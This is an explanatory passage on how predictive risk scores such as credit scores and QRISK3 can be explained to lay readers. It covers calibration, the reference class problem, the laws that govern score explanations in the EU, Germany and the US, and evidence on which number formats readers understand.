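# Explaining Predictive Risk Scores to the Public

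## What a public risk score is and what people need to know about it

A risk score is a number, band or label from a statistical model that indicates how likely a specific outcome is for a case such as a person, household or building. The outcome might be a missed loan payment, a heart attack or a fire. Banks, doctors and public bodies use these scores to decide whom to lend to, whom to treat or what to inspect first. Many now also show the score to the person it describes, who usually has no training in statistics or machine learning.

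### From past cases to a decision

To build a score, analysts start with past cases whose outcomes they already know. FICO's *Research into Scoring More Consumers, Part 2* describes a typical procedure. FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit scores, takes a consumer's credit file at two dates 24 months apart. The earlier file supplies the features, the input data that the model uses, such as a record of late payments. The later file shows whether the consumer was a good or bad payer. Analysts then fit a model, which means they search for the formula that best links the features to the outcome. They can then enter a new applicant's features into the formula to get a probability.

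QRISK3, a British counterpart in health, estimates the chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. Its developers used routine records from general practices. Users of the QRISK calculator enter age, sex, ethnicity, postcode, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol, then answer questions about a dozen or so illnesses, medicines and items of family history. A risk score can also be for a building. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), a guide to designing explanations for people without technical training, lists size, location and age as features an estate agent might use to describe a house. A fire risk model could use the same three features, plus the state of the wiring, and draw on records of which buildings burned in earlier years.

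The public often sees a score without the probability behind it. FICO reports points from 300 to 850 and sorts them into bands: Poor below 580, Fair up to 669, Good up to 739, Very Good up to 799 and Exceptional from 800. More points mean less risk, while a higher QRISK3 percentage means more, so a reader who assumes both work the same way will read one of them backwards. Credit scorers also commonly set their scales so that a fixed number of points doubles the odds of repayment. A ten-point difference therefore means a different change in the probability of repayment at different places on the scale. Nor does a person have a single credit score. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, says in *What is a credit score?* that the figure depends on the scoring model, the source of the data and even the day.

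The last step is a cut-off, the score at which a decision changes. In England, NICE, the body that writes guidelines for the health service, tells doctors to offer a statin to people with a ten-year QRISK3 score of 10% or more. NICE's *Quality statement 3* describes this to patients as a "1 in 10 chance or more". Doctors may still prescribe a statin below the cut-off if the patient wants one or the score may underestimate their risk. A lender may apply its cut-off much more strictly. In both cases, a tiny difference in score can change the decision. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who would choose a biopsy for prostate cancer at a risk of 5% or more. The model's equation put the risk at 5.1%, but when the researchers allowed for uncertainty in the equation, the estimate fell to 4.7%, below the patient's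 threshold for a biopsy.

### A loan refusal

A hypothetical lender has a model that predicts whether an applicant will miss a payment within 12 months. The model uses only two features: whether the applicant has missed a payment before and whether they carry a high credit card balance.

| Applicant's record | Share of applicants | Predicted chance of a missed payment | Expected missed payments among 1,000 applicants |
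|---|---|---|---|
| Neither risk factor | 80% | 6% | 48 out of 800 |
| Earlier missed payment only | 8% | 10% | 8 out of 80 |
| High card balance only | 8% | 8% | 6.4 out of 80 |
| Both | 4% | 18% | 7.2 out of 40 |

The lender refuses anyone above 15%. One applicant has both risk factors, scores 18% and gets a refusal.

The last column adds up to about 70 missed payments per 1,000 applicants, an average of about 7%. If the model is right on average, 7% is also the base rate, which is how common the outcome is among everyone the lender applies the model to. The applicant's risk is roughly two and a half times that. Still, about 33 of the 40 people in the refused group would not have missed a payment during the year, and about 62 of the 70 missed payments would come from people the lender accepts. Neither figure means the model is faulty. When an outcome is uncommon, most people with a high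 score do not have it, and most cases come from the low-risk group because that group is so large.

The lender sets the 15% cut-off by weighing what it earns on good loans against what it loses on bad ones. With a cut-off of 20%, the same applicant with the same score would get the loan.

In the table, an earlier missed payment alone adds 4 percentage points to the 6%, and a high balance alone adds 2. If these effects simply added up, an applicant with both would be at 12%, which the lender would accept. The actual figure is 18%, because the combination adds another 6 points. Anyone who explains the score by saying how much each feature contributed has to decide how to allocate those 6 points, and Shapley values are one rule for doing so.

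### What 18% means for one person

A probability given for one person is the share of similar cases in which the outcome occurs. The model estimates that, of 100 applicants with an earlier missed payment and a high card balance, 18 will miss a payment within a year and 82 will not. Nobody knows which group a particular applicant will be in. Medical sources explain risk the same way. QRISK describes its result as the average risk of people with the same risk factors, and Riley and colleagues suggest that a doctor speak of "a group of 100 individuals with the same characteristics as you".

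*Predicting Adverse Health Outcomes in Long-Term Survivors of a Childhood Cancer* warns against telling a patient with an estimate of 11% that he or she has an 11% chance of heart disease. The paper interprets the estimate to mean that 11 of 100 such people will develop it, and that the count in another hundred might be 10 or 12. That range is too narrow, because with a true rate of 11%, chance alone would quite often produce any number from 8 to 14.

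*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) defines calibration as agreement between the estimated and observed numbers of events. If a model gives each patient in a large group a 10% risk of a condition, about one in ten should have it. To check the loan model, an analyst would take the people who scored about 18% and count how many missed a payment over the next year. If only 9 in 100 did, the model's estimate was twice the observed rate. Comparing the average score for all applicants with their overall rate of missed payments is a weaker test. If that rate were 7%, a model that gave every applicant 7% would pass but wouldn't help a lender decide whom to refuse.

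A model can rank people well by risk and still be poorly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues cite a comparison of two heart-risk models in 2 million British patients. Both were about equally good at ranking people who later fell ill above those who did not, scoring 0.771 and 0.776 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. But one overestimated risk. At a risk cut-off of 20%, it selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the calibrated model selected 110.

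The check also needs plenty of data. Van Calster and colleagues mention a suggested minimum of 200 people with the event and 200 without, which at a base rate of 7% means nearly 2,900 loans. A worse problem is that calibration can be hardest to check for the people a score excludes. A lender that refuses everyone scored at 18% never learns how many of them would have paid. FICO had a similar problem with people whose files held only debt collections or adverse public records and no earlier credit account. Only 18.8% of them built up any repayment history over the next 24 months. Lenders had probably chosen that group with unusual care, and FICO judged that its record was not a safe guide to the other 81.2%.

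Even perfect calibration does not determine who counts as "similar". The refused applicant belongs to several groups with different rates. The rate is 7% among all applicants, 12.7% among those with an earlier missed payment, 11.3% among those with a high card balance, and 18% among those with both. All four rates are correct. Another lender that never looked at card balances could give this applicant a calibrated score of 12.7% and, with the same 15% cut-off, approve the loan.

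Philosophers call this the reference class problem, which Hans Reichenbach described in 1949. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) shows that valid medical models can give the same patient very different risks. Data cannot settle which of them is the patient's own. As *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) explains, analysts can measure the average over a large group and reject a model that gets it wrong, but they cannot measure one person's probability. People disagree about how much this matters. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) objects that calibration within a group does not establish what a score means for a particular member. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) denies that there is a real problem, since analysts can choose a prediction method that promises calibration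 on the groups they care about. On either view, an honest explanation names the group ("of 100 applicants with an earlier missed payment and a high card balance"), because "your risk is 18%" alone hides the fact that somebody chose which group to use.

### What readers ask

*Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) analyses the questions asked by 24 people, including job-seekers, employment counsellors, retired people and care workers. Each heard about either a score for job-seekers' chances of finding work or a wristband that detects falls, and could question the examiner for half an hour before voting on whether to adopt it. Of the 388 questions, 187 concerned how the system worked. That figure overstates the public's interest in technical detail, because many of these questions came up only after the researchers handed out a list written with AI developers and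 designers in mind. Of the 31 questions about which features the system used, most were unprompted and 28 concerned the employment score. People also asked early on about mistakes and limits, and one job-seeker asked whether there was a right of appeal.

These participants were voting on a system and had no scores of their own, which may be why only six questions were about how it would handle a particular case. Someone who has received a refusal letter starts with their own case. Six questions cover most of what that reader needs to know, and the answers for the loan applicant would be roughly as follows.

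- What does the score predict? A missed payment within 12 months. It is no verdict on honesty, or on whether the applicant will eventually repay.
- How high is this? 18%, against an average of about 7% and a cut-off of 15%.
- Which data about me did the lender use? The record of earlier missed payments and the card balance.
- Why this result? Both risk factors are present, and together they raise the estimate by more than the sum of their separate effects.
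- Is it right? That depends on whether the two entries in the file are correct, and on whether about 18 in 100 such applicants really do miss a payment.
- What can I do? Correct a wrong entry, ask for a review, or apply again with a lower card balance, which would bring the model's estimate down to 10%.

People may also need to know why the institution uses a score at all. In a study by Schmude and colleagues, participants asked 18 questions about intentions, and those who saw high risks in a system were the most likely to ask them.

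### The person scored and the person who uses the score

A loan officer or doctor reads a risk score to decide about somebody else, while the applicant reads it after the decision, or at least without the power to make it. Schmude and colleagues call people in the applicant's position "decision subjects" and note that they may want to contest or change a result without ever using the system. Most research on explanations has studied the people who use scores to make decisions.

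Researchers rarely test explanations of AI on people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) counted 128 papers with such a test, 0.7% of the field's output over a decade. In health care, *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) found 82 studies that tested explanations on people. Of these, 75 included participants with formal medical training, and three examined how people who had lived with the condition dealt with the explanations. Researchers in other fields recruit lay participants but usually give them the official's role. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which used novices, and in the standard set-up the participant decides whether to accept the AI's advice. The 112 design questions compiled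 in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) are also meant for professionals, namely domain experts, data analysts and data scientists.

Findings about doctors and people playing loan officers may still apply to applicants, particularly those about how people read numbers and charts. They apply less well where the explanation serves a different purpose, because a doctor can overrule a score, while an applicant can only understand it, dispute it or try to change it.

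### Explanation, understanding and trust

A global explanation describes how the model works across all cases. For the invented lender, the table of four groups is a complete global explanation. A local explanation gives the reason one particular case got its score, such as that the applicant had both risk factors.

Comprehension is understanding measured by questions with right answers, such as how many of 100 similar applicants would miss a payment. Perceived understanding is how well readers say they understand, and it is a poor substitute for comprehension. In Schmude and colleagues' study, an 80-year-old claimed to understand the wristband well and credited media coverage of AI watched on sleepless nights. After half an hour of answers, four participants rated their understanding higher and six rated it lower, while nine felt more confident in their vote. One job-seeker, who may well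 have understood more by then than at the start, said, "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it." *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) summarises a survey of 97 user studies, which found that explanations raise people's belief that they understand, but it remained unclear whether explanations raise trust.

Trust is a reader's stated belief that the score or its maker is dependable, while reliance is whether people act on the score. Raees and Papangelis note that people sometimes have to rely on a system they distrust. Appropriate reliance means accepting scores that are right and rejecting those that are wrong, which experimenters measure by mixing wrong advice in with correct advice.

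The 18% is wrong if the missed payment in the file belongs to somebody else, or if people with this record miss payments much less often than the model predicts. It is not wrong just because the applicant goes on to pay every instalment, since 82 in 100 such applicants were expected to. An applicant can find an error in the file by checking it. An error in the model shows up only in the records of many borrowers, so the applicant has to depend on the lender, or on someone with access to the lender's data, to look for it.

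## What the law requires an explanation to contain

The law requires a lender to answer only some of a refused applicant's questions. Which ones depends on the country, who calculated the score and how much of the decision a human made. European law starts from a general right to information about automated decisions, while American federal law starts from the reasons a lender must give in its refusal letter.

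### The European right to "meaningful information"

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people can ask an organisation what data it holds on them. If the organisation makes automated decisions about them, Article 15(1)(h) also requires it to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to explain the significance and expected consequences of the processing for that person. Article 12 requires the organisation to use clear and plain language and normally to answer within a month. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent to make automated decisions, Article 22 also gives the person the right to have a human intervene, to express their view and to contest the decision.

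For years the difficulty was the scope of Article 22, which covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. A bank could refer a rejected customer to the credit bureau, and the bureau could reply that it had only supplied a number and the bank had made the decision. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026) describes this as a game of ping-pong at the customer's expense.

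In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case concerning SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau (C-634/21). The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. The bureau then owes the explanation, which makes sense because the bureau knows how it calculated the score.

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In Case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court held that the customer could demand an account of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, and neither would a description of every step of the computation, because a lay reader could not follow either of them. A general leaflet on how credit scoring works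 would also be insufficient, because it would not describe what was "actually applied" to her data.

As one example of what might be enough, the Court suggested telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. The loan applicant in the earlier example could be told in a single sentence that, with a lower card balance, the estimate would have been 10%, under the 15% cut-off. This is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have had to be different to change the result. The Court did not make this kind of explanation compulsory.

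Dun & Bradstreet had also claimed trade secret protection. Austrian law generally excluded access when an answer would endanger a trade secret, and the Court found this blanket exclusion incompatible with the GDPR. But the Court did not give the customer an automatic right to see the secret. A company that objects to disclosure must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs both sides' interests in each case.

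### The SCHUFA judgments of October 2026

German credit bureaus had long been in a stronger position than this. In 2014 the Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, ruled on an older version of the data protection act. According to Blasek (2025), the court treated the score formula, the weights and the way a bureau forms its comparison groups as trade secrets, and put their protection ahead of the consumer's interest in transparency.

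The same court ruled on the subject again on 21 October 2026, in four cases against SCHUFA. According to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026), SCHUFA won all four appeals, and the cases went back to the Higher Regional Court in Dresden for a new hearing. But in its written reasons, the court rejected the argument that credit bureaus had relied on most.

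Pfitzer (2026) describes the leading case in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*. In October 2023, SCHUFA sent a man a table of the scores it had passed to its customers over the previous 12 months. Each score came with a rating level, a probability that he would meet his obligations, and marks from "++" to "–" for types of data such as past payment problems or the length of his credit history. The probabilities sent to a single bank ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and SCHUFA did not explain why in its letter. The Dresden court ordered SCHUFA to disclose the weights of the criteria that influenced the score "most strongly" and to explain the score's *Aussagekraft*, or roughly how informative it is.

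The Federal Court set that order aside, mainly because the Dresden court had considered it irrelevant whether the score had harmed the man. The Federal Court read the GDPR as giving him a right to an explanation only if another company relied heavily on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with him.

SCHUFA prints a percentage called the "base score" in its letters to consumers (20.22% in this man's case). It says it calculates this score only for the consumer's information and never sends it to anyone else. If the Dresden court finds this is true, the GDPR gives no right to an explanation of the one score SCHUFA produces specifically for the public.

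The judges made harm much easier to prove. As Pfitzer explains, a consumer has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company, or one of its affiliates, made an unfavourable decision about a contract at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA shows otherwise. Six higher regional courts had demanded more proof from consumers, who cannot see how a bank makes its decisions. The Federal Court was also not persuaded by the argument that banks have a legal duty to assess creditworthiness themselves, because that duty doesn't show how much weight they give the score in practice.

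Where the right applies, SCHUFA's 2023 letter was inadequate. SCHUFA listed types of data with pluses and minuses but did not explain how it arrived at those marks. It must explain the criteria behind them and how it weighs the types of data against one another. It must also explain obvious puzzles, such as very different scores for the same person. It need not supply the formula or every step. SCHUFA can still try to protect a particular detail as a trade secret, but it cannot refuse to explain a score simply by asserting that an explanation would expose one. Even a real secret has no absolute protection, and a court or authority has to weigh it.

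Hubrig welcomes the easier proof but objects that a right that arises only after someone has lost a loan or a flat means transparency can only limit the damage. The objection is strongest for people who want to find a problem before they apply for anything. They can still ask for a copy of their data and correct mistakes in it, but under this reading of the GDPR they can't find out how much each entry affects their score.

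### Germany's checklist

A German provision that took effect a month after the judgments goes some way towards meeting that objection. Section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act has applied since 20 November 2026, and it comes closer than any other law discussed here to a table of contents for an explanation. It covers scores that predict a person's behaviour for a decision about a contract, and credit bureaus' scores for ability and willingness to pay. The text and the lawmakers' reasons are in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), the report of the parliamentary committee that drafted the provision. Whoever creates the score must, on request, give the person:

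- the personal data and the criteria used to create it
- the weighting of categories of criteria, and of the individual criteria that influence the score most, relative to each other
- the *Aussagekraft* of the particular score
- the scores already created and who received them

The information must be precise, intelligible and in plain language, and the committee adds that the wording should suit the audience, such as readers with cognitive impairments. Firms must keep for a year the records they need to answer requests, so that a request does not fail because the records are gone. The text requires only a request and does not mention a refusal or any other harm, so its wording allows a person to ask before applying for a loan, although no court has yet confirmed this.

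The requirement to disclose data and criteria is the easiest to meet. Disclosing the weighting is harder, because the statute seems to be written for models in which each criterion has one fixed weight. In the invented lender's table, a high card balance adds 2 percentage points alone but 8 if the applicant has already missed a payment. A lender could report the average, but the 8 would be more useful to the refused applicant.

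The wording of Section 37a is also a problem, because it uses two phrases, "most strongly" and *Aussagekraft*, that the Federal Court found too vague in the Dresden court's order. The Federal Court told the claimants to rephrase their requests. A statute can be more general than an order that somebody has to enforce, but a credit bureau still has to decide whether to count three criteria or ten as the most influential.

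*Aussagekraft* is the item on which the statute adds most, since the Federal Court held that the GDPR gives no right to an account of it. The committee suggests two ways to convey it: a Gini coefficient, and a comparison with the scores of other parts of the population. The Gini coefficient measures how well a model ranks people. Take, at random, one borrower who later missed a payment and one who didn't. The invented lender's model gives the higher risk to the borrower who missed a payment about 56.5% of the time, if ties count as half. Guesswork would manage 50%. The coefficient stretches this result onto a scale on which guesswork gets 0 and perfect ranking gets 1:

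Gini = 2 × 0.565 − 1 = 0.13

That is a weak model, and a regulator would want to know it. But the figure is a poor explanation for a lay reader. It describes the model as a whole, so an applicant at 6% and an applicant at 18% would receive the same 0.13, although the statute concerns the "particular" score. It also does not show whether the probabilities are right. The two British heart-risk models described earlier would have had nearly identical coefficients, 0.54 and 0.55, although one overestimated risk. "Of 100 applicants like you, about 18 miss a payment" comes much closer to what the score means. Section 37a allows a lender to write that sentence but does not require it.

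The section also restricts what may go into a score. Firms may not use:

- the GDPR's special categories of data, which include health, ethnic origin and religion
- age, sex or name
- data from the person's use of social networks
- payments into and out of bank accounts
- address data

Scorers may not score minors, and the data they use must be demonstrably relevant under a recognised statistical method. The committee considered the old rule too easy to get around because it allowed address data as long as a score was not based on addresses alone. The list excludes data that SCHUFA used to hold for scoring. Rijo reports that SCHUFA's general data type included date of birth, gender and the number of addresses a person had used in business. SCHUFA has since moved to a new score with twelve published criteria.

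Section 37a leaves the GDPR's other exceptions in place, including explicit consent. The AfD group in parliament objected that borrowers would consent to the use of more data to get better terms. If they do, the GDPR will still require an explanation, which will have to cover the extra data.

Finally, the person may contest a decision based on the score, present their own view and have a human decide. The Bundestag committee expected about 20,000 such challenges a year and allowed 15 minutes for each, including gathering the data and writing the reply. These are rough assumptions for estimating costs, but 15 minutes seems better suited to checking a file than to re-examining the model.

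### Credit applications and high-risk AI

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply less readily when a loan officer looks at the 18% and makes a real decision of their own. Article 18(8) of the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, 2023/2225, applies whenever a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, even if a human makes the final decision. It takes effect through national laws that apply from 20 November 2026. The consumer can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. They can also state their view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. The duty falls on the lender, so a bank that buys a score needs to know enough about it to explain it.

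Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a further right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk AI system and the decision seriously affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness and those that price life and health insurance. A score for a building falls outside these categories unless it is used to assess a person's creditworthiness or price their life or health insurance. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it will often add little for credit decisions.

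It is unclear when Article 86 takes effect. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. The postponement covers Chapter III of the Act, which defines and regulates high-risk systems, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Read literally, Article 86 kept its original date. But a lender can argue that no system counts as high-risk until the definition applies, so Article 86 does not yet cover any system. An institution that wants to be safe would answer requests for explanations now.

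### American reasons for refusal

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender to tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the lender denies the application, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying only that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score does not meet this requirement.

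For the invented loan, an adequate letter could name two reasons, an earlier missed payment and a high card balance. It would not have to mention the 18%, the 15% cut-off or the extra risk from the combination. The official commentary on Regulation B says a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. But the lender must give the real reasons, even when the applicant may not see how they relate to creditworthiness.

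Picking the principal reasons involves choosing a comparison group. Under the commentary, a lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants. The two methods can produce different reasons for the same person, and the letter need not state which one the lender used.

A separate statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies if the lender relied on a credit report. The notice must then name the bureau that supplied the report, state that the bureau did not make the decision, and tell the applicant about the rights to get a free copy of the report and to dispute errors in it. If a credit score was used, the notice must also give the score, its date and source, the range of possible scores, and up to four key factors that lowered it, in order of importance. It may list a fifth if the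 number of recent credit enquiries was a key factor.

Some lenders also send score notices to people they accept, instead of notifying those who get worse terms than other borrowers. Those notices must show how the score compares with other consumers' scores, either in a short statement or in a chart such as a bar graph with at least six bars. A person who gets the loan can therefore receive more help interpreting the score than a person who is refused.

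The Act and Regulation B require lenders to give specific and accurate reasons, with no exception for complex models. The CFPB stated in a 2022 circular that a lender cannot avoid giving specific reasons by saying that its algorithm is too opaque to provide them. A second circular, in 2023, warned lenders against ticking the nearest item on the regulator's sample form when it did not reflect the real reason. "Purchasing history", for example, would be too general if particular purchases had led a lender to cut someone's credit limit. The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, apparently not including these two circulars. Withdrawing them would not have changed the duty, because a circular is only the agency's reading of the law.

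Federal law gives refused borrowers no general right to human review. California is one of two states that go further. Its privacy regulator has issued rules for technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in significant decisions, including those on lending and housing. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. On request, they must explain how the technology processed the person's information to produce its output and how they used that output in the decision. People can also opt out, with some exceptions, including when the business offers an appeal to a human who can overturn the result. Businesses may leave trade secrets out of their explanations, which makes the Californian right weaker on this point than the European one. The underlying statute also exempts much of the data that federal credit-reporting and financial privacy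 laws cover, so it does not cover many ordinary loan refusals.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. If an organisation used a high-risk AI system to refuse someone a loan, a job or a home, the law would have required it to disclose the principal reasons, how the system contributed, and the type and source of the data. Lawmakers postponed the law to 30 June 2026 and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower act, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new act still requires a plain-language notice after an adverse decision, describing the decision and the technology's role in it. The person can then ask for further details, correct wrong data and request a human review.

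### The duties side by side

The table compares what each regime requires in the explanation or in the procedure that comes with it. "Alternatives" means telling people what would have produced a different result.

| Regime | Data used | Reasons | Weights | Meaning of the score | Alternatives | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as the courts read it | Yes | Procedure and principles applied to this person | Between types of data, according to Germany's Federal Court | Consequences for the person, but not *Aussagekraft* | One acceptable way to explain | Yes, if the decision rests on contract or consent |
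| Germany, section 37a | Yes | Only through criteria and weights | Yes, for the most influential criteria | Yes | No | Yes |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Not listed separately | Logic of the assessment | No | Effect on the decision | No | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No | Main elements of the decision | No | Role of the system | No | No |
| US Regulation B | No | Specific principal reasons | No | No | No | No |
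| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | Free copy of the credit report | Up to four or five key factors | Order of importance only | Score and range; comparison in some notices | No | No, but the bureau must investigate disputed data |
| California | Through a separate access right | Logic as applied to this person | No | How the business used the output | No | Opt-out or appeal, with exceptions |
| Colorado, from 2027 | On request | Account of the decision | No | Role of the technology | No | On request |

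No regime requires an explanation to include the probability in terms a lay reader could use, such as 18 in 100, or the cut-off that led to the refusal. Both are easy to provide, and without the cut-off an applicant cannot tell whether they missed approval narrowly or by a wide margin.

These laws also don't require anyone to test whether readers understand the explanation, for example by asking refused applicants what the score predicts, which entry counted most against them or what they could do next. Several require clear, plain or intelligible language, but a judge or regulator assesses that by reading the document. An institution can therefore meet every requirement in the table with a text that most of its readers misunderstand, and a legally sufficient explanation may be of little use to someone who wants to contest the result.

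## Stating the score in numbers, words and pictures

A lender that wants a refused applicant to understand the decision should state the score before giving reasons. An applicant who reads "high card balance" without knowing the score cannot tell whether a lower balance would have made much difference. But there are many accurate ways to express an 18% risk, and they leave readers with different impressions.

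| Form | Wording | Likely effect on a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "18%" | Short and familiar, but 18% of what? |
| Frequency | "18 in 100 applicants like you miss a payment within a year" | The group and the period are clear |
| 1 in X | "About 1 in 6" | The risk seems larger, although rounding has cut it to 16.7% |
| Positive frame | "82 in 100 pay on time" | The risk seems smaller and the refusal more puzzling |
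| Ratio | "Three times as high as 6%" | The gap seems large, and many readers will forget the 6% |
| Difference | "12 points higher than 6%" | The gap seems modest, and some will read it as 12% higher |
| Points | "531 on a scale from 100 to 999" | The score looks middling |
| Label | "High risk" | Readers supply a number of their own, often too high |

The 6% is the predicted risk for an applicant with neither risk factor. The points come from an invented scale on which 400 means even odds of missing a payment and each extra 60 points doubles the odds of paying on time.

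Most of the evidence on these formats comes from health research. The Making Numbers Meaningful project reviewed 316 articles, published up to 2020, on communicating probabilities to patients and other lay readers. Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker (2025), in *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review*, explain that the team divided each study into "findings", one for each pair of formats compared on each outcome. A study that compares three formats on three outcomes produces nine findings, so the counts below are of findings, not studies. The team graded evidence by how credible and consistent the findings were, so "strong" evidence can still be evidence of a small effect.

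Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker conclude that there is no "best" format, because one that prompts people to act may make the numbers harder to work with. A public health campaign may have good reason to make a risk feel large, but a lender explaining a refusal does not, and the lender also has an interest in making the refusal look justified.

### Percentages and frequencies

"18%" and "18 in 100" make much the same impression. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, report six findings comparing the two forms. Five showed no difference in how likely the event seemed, and the sixth came from a study that had also changed the layout. However, Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, surveyed 5,520 people in the UK and found that a risk seemed higher as a frequency out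 of 10,000 than as a percentage. Most effects in that research were small, which may be why earlier studies missed this one.

*How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) found strong evidence that people calculate the difference between two risks more accurately from rates such as "18 in 100" than from percentages or "1 in X". However, in one large study in the same review, readers answered questions about a table of drug effects best when it contained only percentages, and did worse with rates or with both together. A sensible compromise is to use a rate in the sentence that explains the score and percentages in any table.

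Stating a risk as a frequency also makes it harder for the writer to leave out the group it refers to. In *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction*, Ngai, Bradbury and Homm (2026) watched 15 people use a diabetes risk display and found that unclear terms and ambiguous statements of risk hindered them. The participants were friends, classmates and relatives with an average age of 28, so a broader public would probably struggle more.

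Decimals rarely help. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) describes a large study in which people remembered whole-number percentages best and did worse with each extra decimal place, up to three. They also found percentages most credible with no more than one decimal place. "17.96%" would therefore be harder to remember than "18%" and no more convincing.

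The "1 in X" form is best avoided. In 16 of the 22 findings that Ancker and colleagues collected, it made a risk seem larger or more worrying than the same risk in another form. It also makes risks harder to compare, because the bigger risk has the smaller number. The applicant's risk is about 1 in 6 and the cut-off is about 1 in 7, so a hurried reader could easily conclude that the applicant was below the cut-off.

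The denominator, the number after "in", should stay the same throughout. UXmatters' *The Impact Number Formats Have on Judgment and Decision Making* (2011) describes an experiment in which people judged how dangerous a disease was. They rated a disease that killed 1,286 of every 10,000 people as more dangerous than one that killed 24 of every 100, although the second was almost twice as deadly. Later studies have not reproduced this effect consistently, and Ancker and colleagues rate the evidence on it as insufficient. There is firmer evidence, from four findings, that people calculate more accurately when denominators match. If the applicant's risk is 18 in 100, the letter should give the average as 7 in 100, not 70 in 1,000.

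### Ratios and differences

A risk of 18% is three times as high as a risk of 6%, and a risk of 0.3% is three times as high as a risk of 0.1%. Without the starting figure, readers can't tell from "three times as high" how likely a missed payment is.

People respond strongly to relative figures such as "cuts the risk by half". Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, report 17 findings on what people intended to do after reading about a change in risk. In 14 of them, a relative figure had more influence than the two probabilities or the difference between them. In *Communicating clinical trial outcomes*, even physicians rated a treatment as more effective, and were more willing to prescribe it, when they saw its benefit in relative terms. They still rated it as more effective when the researchers also gave them the baseline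 risk. Adding a baseline such as "compared with 6%" to "three times as high" may therefore not be enough to correct the impression the ratio gives.

An absolute difference can also be misread. "12 points higher" than 6% means 18%, but "12% higher" means about 6.7%, and many readers do not know the difference between percentage points and per cent. If the lender also uses a points scale, readers may take "12 points" to mean points on that scale.

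Even two ways of stating the same absolute risks can cause different amounts of worry. In two findings on drug side effects, people worried less when the risk was given as a baseline plus a few extra cases than when it was given as two separate totals. By analogy, "6 in 100, plus 12 more" would worry the applicant less than "18 in 100 instead of 6 in 100". The second version is better for a refusal because it gives the applicant's own figure. The lender must still decide whom to compare the applicant with, but whichever group it chooses, it should print both numbers and leave out the ratio.

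### Positive and negative framing

"18 in 100 miss a payment" and "82 in 100 pay on time" describe the same hundred people. Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence, consistent across all 11 findings, that a good outcome seems more likely when the text gives the chance that it will happen instead of the chance that it won't. Results for bad outcomes were less consistent, with four of eight findings showing the same effect. Framing also affects what people choose. They are more willing to accept a treatment when told that 90% of patients survive than when told that 10% die.

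*Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries* reports two randomised trials in which neither framing nor number format affected how well students and consumers understood summaries of medical research. This is compatible with the other results, because a reader can correctly report that 18 in 100 people miss a payment and still find that number alarming.

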